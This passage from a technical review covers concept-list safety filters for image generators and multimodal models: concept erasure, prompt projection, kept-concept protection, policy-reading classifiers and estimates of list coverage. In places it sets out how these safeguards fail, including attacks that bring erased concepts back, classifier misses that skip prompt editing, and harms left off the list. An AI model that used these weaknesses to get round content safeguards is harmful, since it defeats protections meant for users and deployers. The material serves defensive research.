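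Their design replaces each attention layer, where text and picture interact, with three branches that have separate weights. A language model splits every caption in two. "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "An assault rifle", which goes to the unsafe branch, and "A dark object resting on sand", which goes to the shared branch. For a harmless picture, the name of the main object goes to the safe branch instead. If x is the developing picture, each layer computes

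x ← x + Δx_shared + Δx_mode

where Δx_shared is the shared branch's contribution and Δx_mode is that of either the safe or the unsafe branch. After training, the developers discard the unsafe branch.

In a small demonstration, the digits 0 to 4 counted as safe and 5 to 9 as unsafe, and only unsafe digits appeared in thick strokes in the training data. Without its unsafe branch, the model could draw thick versions of 0 to 4, which it had never seen, but didn't draw 5 to 9.

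Sundara Rajan and colleagues then used ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs, and treated 131 classes of dogs and related animals as safe and the other 869 as unsafe. With the better of their two architectures, a classifier recognised the requested safe class in 91% of the generated pictures, compared with 79% for a model trained only on safe data. When the prompt named an unsafe class, it appeared in almost none of the pictures, compared with 56% for a model trained on everything. When the prompt described an unsafe class without naming it, such as "a small red beetle with black spots" for a ladybug, the class still appeared 6.2% of the time.

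The method also worked better than removing concepts from a finished model. With the older of the two architectures, unsafe classes appeared in almost none of the pictures made with the removable branch, compared with 7% for UCE, the best of the four such methods tested, and 28% for SAFREE. However, removing 869 classes is an unusually hard task for methods like SAFREE.

The last test used CC12M, a large collection of varied web pictures. The researchers restricted 11 categories, including weapons, protected characters and five harmless categories added to test the method more broadly. About 38% of the pictures contained at least one restricted category. This version needs only a shared branch and an unsafe branch. In the table, DPG-Bench and PRISM-Bench measure how well the generated pictures follow harmless prompts.

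| Training | Restricted concept appears when requested | DPG-Bench | PRISM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 56.4% | 84.2 | 5.59 |
| Safe data only | 5.9% | 79.3 | 4.79 |
| All data, unsafe branch removed | 13.3% | 82.3 | 5.02 |

On DPG-Bench, the removable branch recovered 61% of the quality lost to filtering, but on PRISM-Bench it recovered only 29%. Restricted concepts also appeared more than twice as often as with full deletion. That trade-off may be reasonable for cartoon characters but probably isn't for the most serious harms.

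Some of the suppression on CC12M may come from rewriting the prompts. The software also splits users' prompts, so if someone asks for a rifle, the shared branch should receive the request without the rifle. Giving the same rewritten prompts to the model trained on all data would show how much the missing branch contributes.

This approach also depends on a list and a detector. If the labelling model misses a rifle in a picture, that picture trains the shared branch, which stays in the final model. Sundara Rajan and colleagues present their method as a solution only for concepts that developers know before training, and they expect later additions to the list to still need other safeguards.

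Two other proposals keep the hazardous knowledge for users who are allowed to have it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) puts a language model's restricted ability in an extra module that developers can switch off. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) leaves hazardous sentences in the training text but puts a marker in front of each one. Further training teaches the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse otherwise. Because the knowledge stays in the weights, this method suits a model that a company runs on its own servers better than one that anybody can download.

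## How can a long list be applied without damaging harmless content?

Developers can remove a harmful concept from a generator's representations even if they think of it only after training, but removing the span of a long list damages safety-adjacent content. Some of this damage is avoidable because most entries are irrelevant to most prompts. For example, a safeguard doesn't need to remove the direction for "Corpse" when a user requests a cartoon princess. It can instead select the relevant entries for each prompt, or use a second list of concepts to preserve.

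### Selecting entries with a classifier

The list in *InGuard* has 34 entries: 13 for pornography, 11 for gore, and the English and Chinese names of five protected characters, such as Elsa and Doraemon. A small classifier takes the average of the prompt's token vectors and scores the prompt from 0 to 5 for pornography and for gore. It also identifies which protected character, if any, the prompt refers to. The system blocks the most extreme prompts, leaves low-risk prompts unchanged and edits the rest.

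To edit a prompt, the system builds the projector P from the relevant entries only. A prompt about Elsa loses at most the two directions of her names, while any gore grade above zero brings in all 11 gore entries. As in SAFREE, the system leaves out one token at a time and measures the residual of the remaining prompt. If rᵢ is the residual's length without token i, divided by the average for the other tokens, the token's vector pᵢ becomes

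(1 − γᵢ)pᵢ + γᵢ(I − P)P_ctx pᵢ, with γᵢ = sigmoid((rᵢ − 1 − α)/τ)

Here P_ctx projects onto the span of the leave-one-out averages, α sets the threshold, and τ sets how gradually the editing begins. SAFREE edits a token fully or not at all, whereas this formula applies half the edit to a token at the threshold.

The formula also applies SAFREE's two projections in the opposite order. In the earlier example with the toxic direction (1, 0) and the token (1, 1), SAFREE's order restored half of the toxic component. When γᵢ is 1, removing the toxic component last gives (0, 1), so none of it remains. But the result can lie outside the prompt's span, where the generator may handle it less well.

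Alibaba AAIG compared this editing step with SAFREE on prompts that the classifier had flagged. The table gives the share of unsafe pictures that became safe and the share of harmless pictures whose meaning changed.

| Generator | Made safe, SAFREE | Made safe, InGuard's step | Harmless altered, SAFREE | Harmless altered, InGuard's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 49.2% | 67.0% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
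| Qwen-Image-2512 | 46.7% | 55.9% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 21.4% | 29.9% | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 58.2% | 67.6% | 10.0% | 4.9% |
| InternVL-U | 29.2% | 54.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% |

InGuard's step did better on both measures in every generator, but the comparison doesn't show that selecting entries is the reason. The two methods differ in the order of the projections and in how gradually they edit, and Alibaba AAIG set α separately for each generator and category. No experiment turns off the selection alone. The comparison also used only flagged prompts, so it doesn't test whether selection leaves other prompts unchanged, which is its main expected benefit.

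These figures are much lower than the headline result of 97.9% to 98.8% of requests ending safely. That rate covers the whole system and counts every blocked request as safe. In HunyuanImage, the editing step made fewer than a third of the unsafe pictures safe, so most of the protection must come from blocking. A detector that checks the unfinished picture partway through denoising does some of that blocking.

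The classifier had an overall recall of 95.1% to 98.8%, and it wrongly flagged 3.8% to 6.6% of harmless prompts. Both results are for prompts from the same benchmark that supplied its training data. If it classifies a risky prompt as harmless, the editing step never runs. It also identifies only one character per prompt, so a scene with both Elsa and Doraemon keeps one of them. The detector may still catch these mistakes, but it checks for the same three kinds of content, so a hateful caricature without blood, nudity or a protected character could pass both the classifier and the detector.

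### Selecting entries with matched pairs

The counterfactual method of Park and colleagues selects categories without training a classifier. It uses its 30 matched pairs of terms for each of the seven categories. For a prompt vector x, a harmful term u and its harmless partner b, the pair's margin is

m = cos(x, u) − cos(x, b)

The margin is positive if the prompt is closer to the harmful term. The method combines the 30 margins of a category into one score,

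s = 0.1 × ln(average of exp(m/0.1))

which lies between their average and their maximum. It selects up to three categories with positive scores. If there are none, it leaves the prompt unchanged.

The method then takes each selected category's direction from harmless to harmful, scaled to length one, as q. It edits a token vector h only if q·h + 0.05‖h‖ is positive, and replaces it with

h − (q·h + 0.05‖h‖)q

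This is the smallest change that puts the token on the harmless side with a margin of 5% of the token's length. Suppose q is (1, 0). The token (3, 4) becomes (−0.25, 4), while (−3, 4) stays unchanged because it is already on the harmless side. Projection would turn both into (0, 4). When a token violates the condition for several categories, the method finds the nearest vector that meets the condition for all of them.

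A second correction adjusts the picture during the first 30% of the denoising steps. It compares the generator's predictions for harmful terms with those for their harmless partners, and reduces the prompt's influence where the prompt pushes the picture towards the harmful terms.

Park and colleagues compared the full method with a single projection used for every prompt. They tested both on three random samples of 30 harmful prompts and used a nudity detector to check the images. On average, 45.6% of prompts (about 14 of 30) still produced nudity with the single projection, compared with 6.7% (about 2 of 30) with the full method. The samples are small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

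When the researchers raised the limit on categories from three to all seven, the rate was again 6.7%, and the pictures matched their prompts only slightly less well. The improvement must therefore come mostly from other differences, such as the matched pairs and the second correction, rather than from the limit. Every prompt in these samples was harmful, so the results can't show how much selection helps harmless ones.

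The researchers compared three edits inside the text encoder, each using 16 directions. Deleting directions fitted to harmful terms disturbed harmless content most. Using the differences between paired terms disturbed it less, and using only the differences for the selected categories disturbed it least. The full method barely changed how well complete pictures matched everyday captions, with a score of 0.309 against 0.312 for the unprotected generator. For safety-adjacent prompts, however, the evidence from pictures consists of selected examples.

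The method also reduced harms other than nudity. On 379 I2P prompts, the average rate of unsafe content across the seven categories fell from 37.8% to 15.9%. The judging model counted weak or symbolic evidence of harm as well as clear cases, so some of the remaining 15.9% may be mild.

The number of pairs made little difference. On another sample of 30 prompts, the rate of nudity was 10.0% with all the pairs and 8.9% with a quarter of them. The choice of pairs mattered somewhat more. On one collection of prompts, the rate ranged from 1.0% to 7.6% depending on which language model wrote the list. These tests measured only nudity, so they don't show that seven or eight pairs are enough for hate or illegal activity.

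The method can miss a listed harm if a prompt resembles only one pair in that harm's category. In a made-up example, a prompt has a margin of 0.2 with one pair and −0.03 with the other 29. Its score for the category is negative, so the method treats the category as absent despite the strong match. Adding irrelevant pairs to a category can therefore hide a relevant one.

### Protecting neighbouring concepts

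The second remedy is a list of concepts to keep, which *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) adds to AdaVD. AdaVD subtracts the part of each value vector that lies along the target concept's vector. But the vector for one celebrity also encodes what faces have in common, so subtracting everything along it can change other people's faces.

Their method, CARE (Covariance-Aware Retained-subspace Erasure), removes a different direction,

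d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹t

The rows of B are the value vectors of M kept concepts, and γ is positive and sets the strength of the protection. The inverse shrinks the parts of t along directions where the kept concepts are strong, so d points more towards what is specific to the target. If γ is very large, the kept concepts have no influence and CARE removes t itself, as AdaVD does. As γ approaches zero, d approaches the part of t at right angles to every kept concept. Removal then leaves any vector in the span of the kept concepts unchanged.

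The two-number encoder from the start shows the drawback. "Stabbing" is (3, 4), "surgery" is (0, 5) and "picnic" is (−4, 3), all of length 5. The developers remove "stabbing" and keep "surgery". The table gives the lengths after removal, without the shift factor that AdaVD and CARE both use.

| γ | Direction removed | "Stabbing" | "Surgery" | "Picnic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | (3, 4) | 0 | 3 | 5 |
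| 25 | (3, 2) | 1.7 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Close to 0 | (1, 0) | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Full protection of "surgery" leaves "stabbing" with 64% of its squared length. The remaining vector, (0, 4), points in the same direction as "surgery". The generator may draw a harmless operation if that direction represents doctors and operating theatres, but the picture may still be harmful if it represents blades and open wounds. Protecting "surgery" also damages "picnic", which plain removal did not change. In CARE, the shift factor would prevent this damage because "picnic" has no similarity to "stabbing".

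CARE often improved both removal and preservation. When it erased the actor Bruce Lee, the score for how well pictures matched his name fell to 18.4, compared with 20.7 for AdaVD and 30.8 without erasure. Pictures of Tom Cruise changed by 5.9 on the FID measure, compared with 13.1 for AdaVD. But when CARE erased Snoopy and Mickey together, Mickey's score was 22.6, compared with 19.9 for AdaVD, so protection made Mickey harder to remove.

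Too much protection can stop removal almost completely. In a smaller test on Bruce Lee, lowering γ from 0.2 to 0.1 raised the score from 17.2 to 30.0, nearly the same as with no erasure. The change is abrupt, so developers would have to check γ for each new target.

The choice of kept concepts matters more than their number. Upman and colleagues got similar results with 2 to 10 of them. But when the kept concepts were closely related to the target, Bruce Lee, his score rose from 17.2 to 22.9, because the protected directions included much of what identifies him. Unrelated concepts protected other people less well. A good kept concept is therefore close enough to the target to share the features worth keeping, but distinct enough not to protect the target too.

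Such entries are harder to find for broad harms. Tom Cruise and Bruce Lee are easy to tell apart, but a surgical photograph and a gory one can show much the same thing. Upman and colleagues tested CARE on characters, art styles and celebrities, not on violence or nudity, so we don't know how well it works when harmful and harmless content share most of their features.

### Editing the weights with two projections

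Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, put the list of kept concepts into a permanent change to the generator's weights. (This is not the group that built T2I-RiskyPrompt.) For a weight matrix W₀ and a target vector c, the first projection finds a replacement c*, the part of c that lies in the span of some safe concepts. The second finds a change ΔW that satisfies two conditions:

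ΔWk = 0 for every kept concept k, and (W₀ + ΔW)c = W₀c*

The edited layer then gives the same output as before for every kept concept, and responds to the target as if it were the replacement. If c⊥ is the part of the target at right angles to all the kept concepts, the smallest such change is

ΔW = W₀(c* − c)c⊥ᵀ/‖c⊥‖²

As long as c⊥ isn't zero, double projection moves a single target all the way to its replacement, whereas CARE can leave much of the target in place. But double projection divides by ‖c⊥‖², so a short c⊥ can require a large change to the weights. If the target has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to a kept concept, a vector of the same length as the target that points along c⊥ moves about seven times as far as the target does. Such a vector could belong to a harmless concept that isn't on the list.

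A replacement close to the target keeps the change small but may leave the harm in place. If the safe concepts are the same as the kept ones, the method does exactly what CARE does as γ approaches zero. "Stabbing" again moves all the way to its replacement, (0, 4), which is the part it shares with "surgery". Double projection has no shift factor, so "picnic" also shrinks from 5 to 3.

To erase several targets at once, the method solves for one change that fits them all as closely as possible. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound on how far the layer's output moves for each target cᵢ,

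‖ΔWcᵢ‖ ≥ σ‖yᵢ‖

where σ is positive under a condition on the intended changes, and yᵢ has a length between 0 and 1. If the parts of the targets outside the protected directions are linearly independent, every yᵢ has length 1 and every target reaches its replacement. If a target lies entirely inside the protected directions, yᵢ is zero and the edit doesn't affect that target at all. The bound also says only that the output moves, not that the resulting picture is harmless.

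Zhang and colleagues erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. A classifier recognised the erased object in 0.8% of pictures on average, down from 85.9%, and its accuracy on the other nine kinds fell by 2.4 percentage points. With UCE, which only balances erasure against preservation, the classifier still recognised the erased object in 7.8% of pictures, and its accuracy on the other kinds fell by 6.7 points.

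The edit still did some damage to the other nine kinds, even though the method is designed to leave kept concepts unchanged. The guarantee covers the listed vectors, but a word's vector in a real prompt also depends on its position and the words around it. On FLUX, the researchers edited the embedding layers, before the surrounding words affect a word's vector, and the average loss was only 0.6 points. These figures measure damage to concepts that the method was told to keep, so they don't show what happens to other harmless concepts.

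A very long list of kept concepts can also prevent erasure, because each linearly independent entry takes away one direction that erasure could use. In the two-number encoder, keeping both "surgery" and "picnic" leaves no direction for changing "stabbing". Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping only close neighbours of the target, since earlier work found that erasing a concept mostly affects those. Their method also lets developers protect only the strongest directions of a long list, but then kept concepts can change slightly.

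### Harms on neither list

A long list does less damage to harmless content if the safeguard selects which entries to apply to each prompt. If developers add a category for forged documents, prompts about boxing are unaffected unless the safeguard selects that category for them. With a single projection for the whole list, each new entry would affect every prompt. Selection therefore lets developers add more entries, but they still have to anticipate which concepts to include.

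For a harm that isn't on the list, selecting which directions to remove can give less protection than removing them all in a single projection. In the example of the eighth harm, the first three of the seven listed directions accounted for all of the coverage. A safeguard that selects those three removes as much of the harm as one that deletes all seven, with less damage to other content, but a safeguard that selects none of the seven removes none of the harm.

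The harmless half of a pair can make such a miss more likely. Park and colleagues' list pairs "terrorism" with "politics". A request for a realistic but fabricated picture of a politician is probably closer to "politics" than to "terrorism", so this pair would count as evidence that the prompt is harmless. The pair correctly separates politics from terrorism, but no pair represents the harm of deceiving people.

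Park and colleagues tested their method, which uses a list of seven categories, on the 20 kinds of harm in ViSU. It reduced the rate of unsafe pictures from 32.0% to 11.5%, whereas Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE, with the same seven categories, left more than half of the unsafe pictures. The researchers conclude that the gain comes from how their method corrects prompts rather than from a richer list. That seems right, but the average across all 20 kinds doesn't show how much the method helped with harms outside the seven categories.

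A list of concepts to keep can also protect an unlisted harm. If developers keep both "kids" and "wine", the strictest form of CARE and double projection both leave every sum of the two vectors unchanged. In a real encoder, the vector for "kids drink wine" won't be an exact sum, but the closer it is to one, the less either method can change it.

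## How are lists extended, and when is a list long enough?

A concept list goes out of date as new harms appear and people invent new words for old ones. Policies also change. A company that adds a medical service, for example, may want to allow nudity there that it blocks on its social network. When developers replace the model, the stored vectors no longer match the words they came from.

### New words and new meanings

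"Gammon" once meant only ham but has also become a political insult. A list without the word misses the insult, and a list with it flags recipes. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, use it as an example of how hateful language changes. They tested 20 language models and moderation tools on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The best of them, GPT-4o, had an F1 score on hateful posts of 0.76 in 2017 and 0.60 in 2022. (F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged posts that are really hateful.)

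Most of this fall probably comes from hateful posts becoming rarer, not from changes in language. When hateful posts are rarer, false alarms make up more of what a detector flags, so F1 falls even if the detector works as well as before. One small model in the comparison scored zero on hateful posts in every year. If it labelled every post harmless, its scores on harmless posts imply that the hateful share of the data fell from about 50% to 29%. Given those shares, GPT-4o's scores imply a recall of about 81% in both 2017 and 2022, and a false-alarm rate that rose from 31% to 36%. All of these posts also predate the end of GPT-4o's training data in 2023.

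A second experiment by Di Bonaventura and colleagues isolates the effect of vocabulary. In each of 341 sentence pairs, the second sentence replaces one word with a recent coinage of the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling". The label should stay the same, but six of the 20 models changed it in more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o changed it in 9.4%. Many of the new words have nothing to do with hate, so the test is a better measure of a classifier's sensitivity to unfamiliar words than of how often it misses a new slur.

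Detectors seem to do worse on text that is newer than they are. In *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025), the accuracy of a published hate speech model fell from 90% to 76% on newer posts. *HALTT* (2026) cites earlier studies that also found sharp drops on text from a different period than the training data. Coded terms can also be common. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) found them in at least 11% of 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' feeds on two Chinese platforms.

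### Adding words that resemble the list

The simplest way to extend a list is to look for words that people use in the same way as the listed ones. Ali and colleagues cleaned several public word lists down to 749 English entries. They then computed embeddings for the words in their collection of posts and proposed every word with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 to an entry. Human reviewers rejected 36% of the proposed words as harmless or irrelevant.

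That check matters because a bad entry produces more bad entries. One of the public lists includes "India" as a slur. If Ali and colleagues had left it in, the search would have proposed the names of other countries. The method also depends on new words appearing in contexts similar to those of words already on the list. It can find a new insult for a familiar target, but it may miss a new kind of fraud that has its own vocabulary.

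### PARSE: testing the edited generator for what is left

PARSE, the method in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, extends a list by checking whether an image generator can still draw the erased concept. It first splits the text encoder's vocabulary into a list of words to erase and a list of words to keep. To choose the words to erase, it measures how each word changes the generator's prediction during denoising and selects those whose effect is most like the target's. It then checks sample pictures for the selected words and drops any word whose pictures don't show the target. When the target is "apple", this check should drop "fruit", because many pictures of fruit contain no apples.

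PARSE removes from the erase directions anything that lies in the span of the kept words, and projects out what remains. It then repeats a loop:

1. Search the edited generator for an input vector v that still produces the target.
2. Scale v to length one and subtract the parts that lie in the erased span and in the kept span.
3. If the residual is longer than 0.6, add its direction to the erased span and edit the generator again. Otherwise stop.

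The loop runs at most five times. A residual of length 0.6 holds 36% of the vector's squared length, so PARSE adds a direction only when a large part of it is new and doesn't conflict with the kept words.

The table gives the percentage of pictures that still showed the target concept, with and without the loop. The last two columns give the range across the tests designed to bring the concept back.

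| Target | Direct prompts, no safeguard | Direct prompts, no loop | Direct prompts, with loop | Attempts to bring it back, no loop | Attempts to bring it back, with loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 65.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 20–27 | 2.7–5.4 |
| Van Gogh's style | 76.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 4.5–10 | 0–6.0 |
| Garbage truck | 96.2 | 4.0 | 0 | 6–13 | 0–8.6 |

For nudity, the loop made no difference on direct prompts, so testing only those prompts would have made the first list look long enough. Pictures for everyday captions hardly changed, with an FID between 14.2 and 14.4 for all three targets, compared with 14.2 for the unedited generator.

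The stopping rule doesn't show that the concept is gone. A residual can be short because the kept words cover most of the vector, in which case the loop stops while the input still works. In the two-number encoder, suppose "surgery" is on the list to keep and the search finds the vector for "stabbing", (3, 4). Scaling it to length one gives (0.6, 0.8), and subtracting the part along "surgery" leaves (0.6, 0). This residual has length exactly 0.6, which isn't above the threshold, so PARSE would leave "stabbing" alone.

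PARSE's kept list has about 40,000 words on average, but the text encoder has only 768 dimensions. That many words almost certainly span the whole space, and protecting all of it would leave nothing to erase. Since PARSE does erase concepts, it presumably protects only part of the space.

PARSE can fill out an incomplete entry on a list, but it can't identify missing entries, because someone has to name the target and supply example pictures of it. According to the paper, the method is also limited on concepts that need several words or depend on context, because it works with single vocabulary items. "Underage drinking" would be such a concept.

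### DACO: starting with a dictionary of 15,661 concepts

Developers can also start with a very broad list and decide later which entries are harmful. Luo, Yang and colleagues built such a list in *DACO* for chat models that take both text and pictures. They took the noun concepts in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and ended up with 15,661 entries, including "taco" and "psychological warfare".

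For each concept, CLIP selects 50 captioned pictures that match it and 50 that don't. The score multiplies the caption's similarity to the concept by the picture's, so both have to match for the score to be high. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09, while two of 0.5 give 0.25, although both pairs average 0.5. The concept's vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for the two sets. A larger model then rates each concept as desirable or undesirable.

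These vectors serve as the starting point for a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation z as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary,

z ≈ c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + b

where the w's are the dictionary's vectors, called atoms, b is a constant and nearly all the weights c are zero. In the version that worked best, 64 of the weights can be active at once. Training moves the atoms away from their starting points, so Luo and colleagues have to label them afterwards. They average the vectors of the most undesirable concepts and label an atom undesirable if its cosine similarity to that average is at least 0.89. They label desirable atoms in the same way. While the model writes its answer, DACO removes the contribution of each undesirable atom and adds a fixed amount of each desirable one.

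In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, DACO raised the average safety score from 0.65 to 0.98 on one collection of harmful requests and from 0.54 to 0.84 on another, where 1 means safe. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test covering 30 subjects fell from 54.6% to 52.1%. The model refused 11% of harmless requests that look risky, compared with 9% without DACO and 22% with a safety instruction in the prompt. Using the concept vectors as the autoencoder's starting point raised the safety score on the second collection only slightly, from 0.82 to 0.84. This comparison doesn't measure the dictionary's whole contribution, because DACO also uses the dictionary to label the atoms.

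A learned dictionary of this size still has gaps. The best autoencoders accounted for 89% to 90% of the variance in the activations. DACO changes only the components it can express as atoms, so the other 10% or so stays in the model, and harmful content could be readable there.

The labels are a bigger limitation. The undesirable atoms all have a similarity of at least 0.89 to the same average, so any two of them have a similarity of at least 0.58 to each other. Two atoms in the dictionary typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the undesirable atoms form one tight cluster. If the atom for some kind of fraud is outside that cluster, DACO leaves it unchanged, even though the dictionary contains it. Luo and colleagues tried a looser limit, but beyond a certain point both safety and accuracy got worse. Using several averages, one for each group of harms, might help, but they chose a single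 average to save computation, though they mention this option.

WordNet also limits what the dictionary can name. WordNet won't include a recently coined slur. The larger model also rates "kids" and "wine" separately, so the combination isn't marked as harmful. Training may produce an atom for a harm that has no entry, but a person or a model still has to recognise it. Luo and colleagues suggest adding specialist datasets when developers need to control a new domain.

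### Classifiers that read a written policy

A policy-reading classifier, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, receives the policy as text along with the content it judges. Developers can add a category, narrow a definition or write an exception for medical pictures, and the change applies to the next item without retraining. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI uses an internal version to update its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers also start from written rules, but Anthropic uses the rules to generate training examples, so a new rule takes effect only after retraining.

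OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model judged a text correctly under every policy it was given in 46.3% of cases. This measure is strict, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score about 47%. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better, and that reading a policy for every item takes a lot of time and computation.

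According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company saves computation by first running small, fast classifiers in areas such as biology and self-harm, and the policy-reading model checks only the content they select. This weakens the main advantage of a written policy. If developers add a rule about forged documents but no fast classifier selects such documents, the policy-reading model never checks them.

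A classifier may also keep enforcing a rule that developers have deleted. *LPG* (2026) tested this by removing only the rule that each harmful example broke, which made "safe" the correct answer. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to check custom policies, switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model, switched in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard seems to rely partly on criteria for harm that are not in the policy it is given.

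Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, tested models on policies that were absent from training. They wrote 28 policies for pictures by combining seven kinds of risk with settings such as medical education and family platforms. Their larger model had an F1 of 86.8 on 16 policies of the familiar type and 67.0 on the 12 held-out policies. For the smaller model, F1 fell from 85.6 to 47.8. People scored slightly higher on the held-out set (91) than on the familiar one (89), and Gemini 3 Flash, which had not had this training, rose from 67.0 to 74.2, so the held-out policies weren't harder in themselves. They cover the same seven kinds of risk, however, so F1 could fall further on a new kind of harm.

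Training on more policies doesn't necessarily solve this. When *UniGuard* (2026) added the training policies of one benchmark, the score on that benchmark rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but the scores on two others barely changed.

The hardest test uses policies about things that don't exist. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) has three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The first has rules that apply separately, the second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third has a similar structure but uses invented concepts, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the classifier identified exactly the rules that were broken.

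| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 16 | 54.0 | 38.6 | 46.5 |
| Exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3 | 2.0 | 42.3 |
| Invented concepts | 33 | 12.9 | 0.2 | 8.0 |

GPT-5.5's results look worse than they are because a longer policy gives it more chances to make a mistake. If errors on different rules were independent, its scores would correspond to an error rate of about 4% per rule for the first two policies and 6% for the third. Some of those errors may be in the labels, which came from other language models, and experts agreed with just over 90% of the labels they reviewed. In contrast, gpt-oss-safeguard's performance does collapse on long policies. Developers can avoid much of this by giving the model one rule at a time, with its exceptions, but that doesn't help much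 with invented concepts.

### One update

To update a list, developers first collect misses, meaning harmful content that the safeguard let through. User reports are the easiest source, but they over-represent harms that users notice and object to. A random sample of passed content avoids this bias, but in the earlier example of a service with a million prompts, reviewers would have to read about 43,000 passed prompts to find 100 misses. Before changing the list, developers should set some misses aside for testing. Otherwise they will test the new list on the same prompts they used to write it, as happened with the keyword list in T2I-RiskyPrompt.

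Developers then have to decide whether each miss needs a new entry or a better vector for an old one. A quick test is to rewrite the missed prompt using the wording of the closest entry. If "a police officer guns down a crowd" gets through but "a police officer shoots a crowd" doesn't, the concept is on the list but its vector is too narrow. More examples of the concept, or matched harmful and harmless pairs, may fix it. If no entry fits, the list needs a new one. This is easy to add in a system like Latent Guard, which only has to embed it. If the harm comes from a combination of concepts, developers can list the combination as a theme or write a policy rule.

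Developers can calculate what a new anchor would add before they use it. If P is the projector for the current list and a is the new anchor, let r be the residual (I − P)a scaled to length one. The new entry raises the coverage of any vector h by

(r · h)²/‖h‖²

In the earlier example with two anchors in three dimensions, the third anchor gives r = (0, 0, 1). It raises coverage of the harmful vector (0.48, 0.36, 0.8) by 64 percentage points and coverage of the harmless vector (0, −0.8, 0.6) by 36. Developers can run the same calculation on the misses they set aside and on harmless words such as "surgery" and "boxing", and drop the new entry if coverage of the harmless words rises too much. For a whole new category, the held-out transfer ratio shows how much the old list already covered. For a detector, they can count how many more of the misses it flags with the new entry.

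The complete system still needs to be tested on harmless content about safety-related topics, even after calculations on vectors. If none of 300 such prompts gets a worse response, the true share that would is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would leave all 300 unharmed only about 5% of the time. The developers should replace some of the prompts regularly, since they will gradually choose entries that happen to pass a fixed test. At the same time, they should look for entries that cause many false alarms and catch little. This can happen when a word loses its hateful meaning, for instance because the group it targets starts using it proudly.

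Developers should record the entries, their vectors and thresholds, the encoder version, the policy text and the test results under one version number. If misses rise, they can run the old version on the new traffic to find out whether a change in the list or in the traffic caused the rise.

When developers replace the encoder, they have to recompute every direction, even if the new vectors have the same length as the old ones, because training doesn't fix which axis stands for what. If a new version of the two-number encoder rotates every vector a quarter turn clockwise, the similarities between words stay the same, but "stabbing" moves from (3, 4) to (4, −3) and "picnic" moves from (−4, 3) to (3, 4). A safeguard that still uses the old anchor would then remove "picnic" completely and leave "stabbing" untouched. Developers also have to retest the thresholds.

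The work needed to move a list to a new model differs a lot between methods. PARSE takes 4.9 hours on eight graphics processors to measure a new generator's vocabulary, then about 11 minutes on one processor to erase a concept. DACO requires new concept vectors and a new autoencoder. A written policy can be reused unchanged, but developers should still repeat the tests because a different model may interpret it differently.

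### Estimating what the list still lacks

No finite amount of testing can show that a list is complete, but developers can estimate how often they will meet something new. The statistician I. J. Good published the standard method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose reviewers collect 1,000 harmful incidents and sort them by type, and 40 of the types appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident belongs to an unseen type is

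number of types seen once / number of incidents = 40/1,000 = 4%

We can see why this works by removing each incident in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other 999. Only the 40 single incidents have a type that doesn't, so 4% of the incidents would have been of a new type to someone who had seen only the others.

If the list has an entry for every type seen so far, this 4% is an estimate of u, the share of harmful prompts that no entry names. With the earlier recall figures of 90% on listed harms and 30% on unlisted ones, the safeguard would miss 9.6% of all harmful prompts because they are poorly matched to existing entries, and 2.8% because they have no entry. Developers would then gain more from improving vectors than from adding entries. The list could be long enough by this measure even if missing 12.4% of harmful prompts in total is too many for the safeguard to be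 good enough.

The estimate depends on how finely the reviewers divide the types. If they sort the 1,000 incidents into ten broad categories, every category will probably appear many times and the estimate will be zero. If they treat each unusual wording as its own type, the estimate could be 50%. The types should be about as specific as the list's entries. The estimate also doesn't account for severity, so the missing 4% could be mostly mild or could include the worst harm.

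Good-Turing assumes that the incidents are independent random draws from a source that doesn't change. Incidents collected through the developers' own detector don't meet this condition. Suppose the 960 other incidents belong to common types, and the detector catches 90% of those but only 30% of the 40 rare ones. The reviewers then see 864 common incidents and 12 that are each the only one of their type, so the estimate is 12/876, or 1.4%. Because the detector misses more of the rare harms, the list looks more complete than it is. A random sample of all traffic would avoid this bias, but at the rates in the earlier example, reviewers would need to read about 100,000 prompts to find 1,000 harmful ones.

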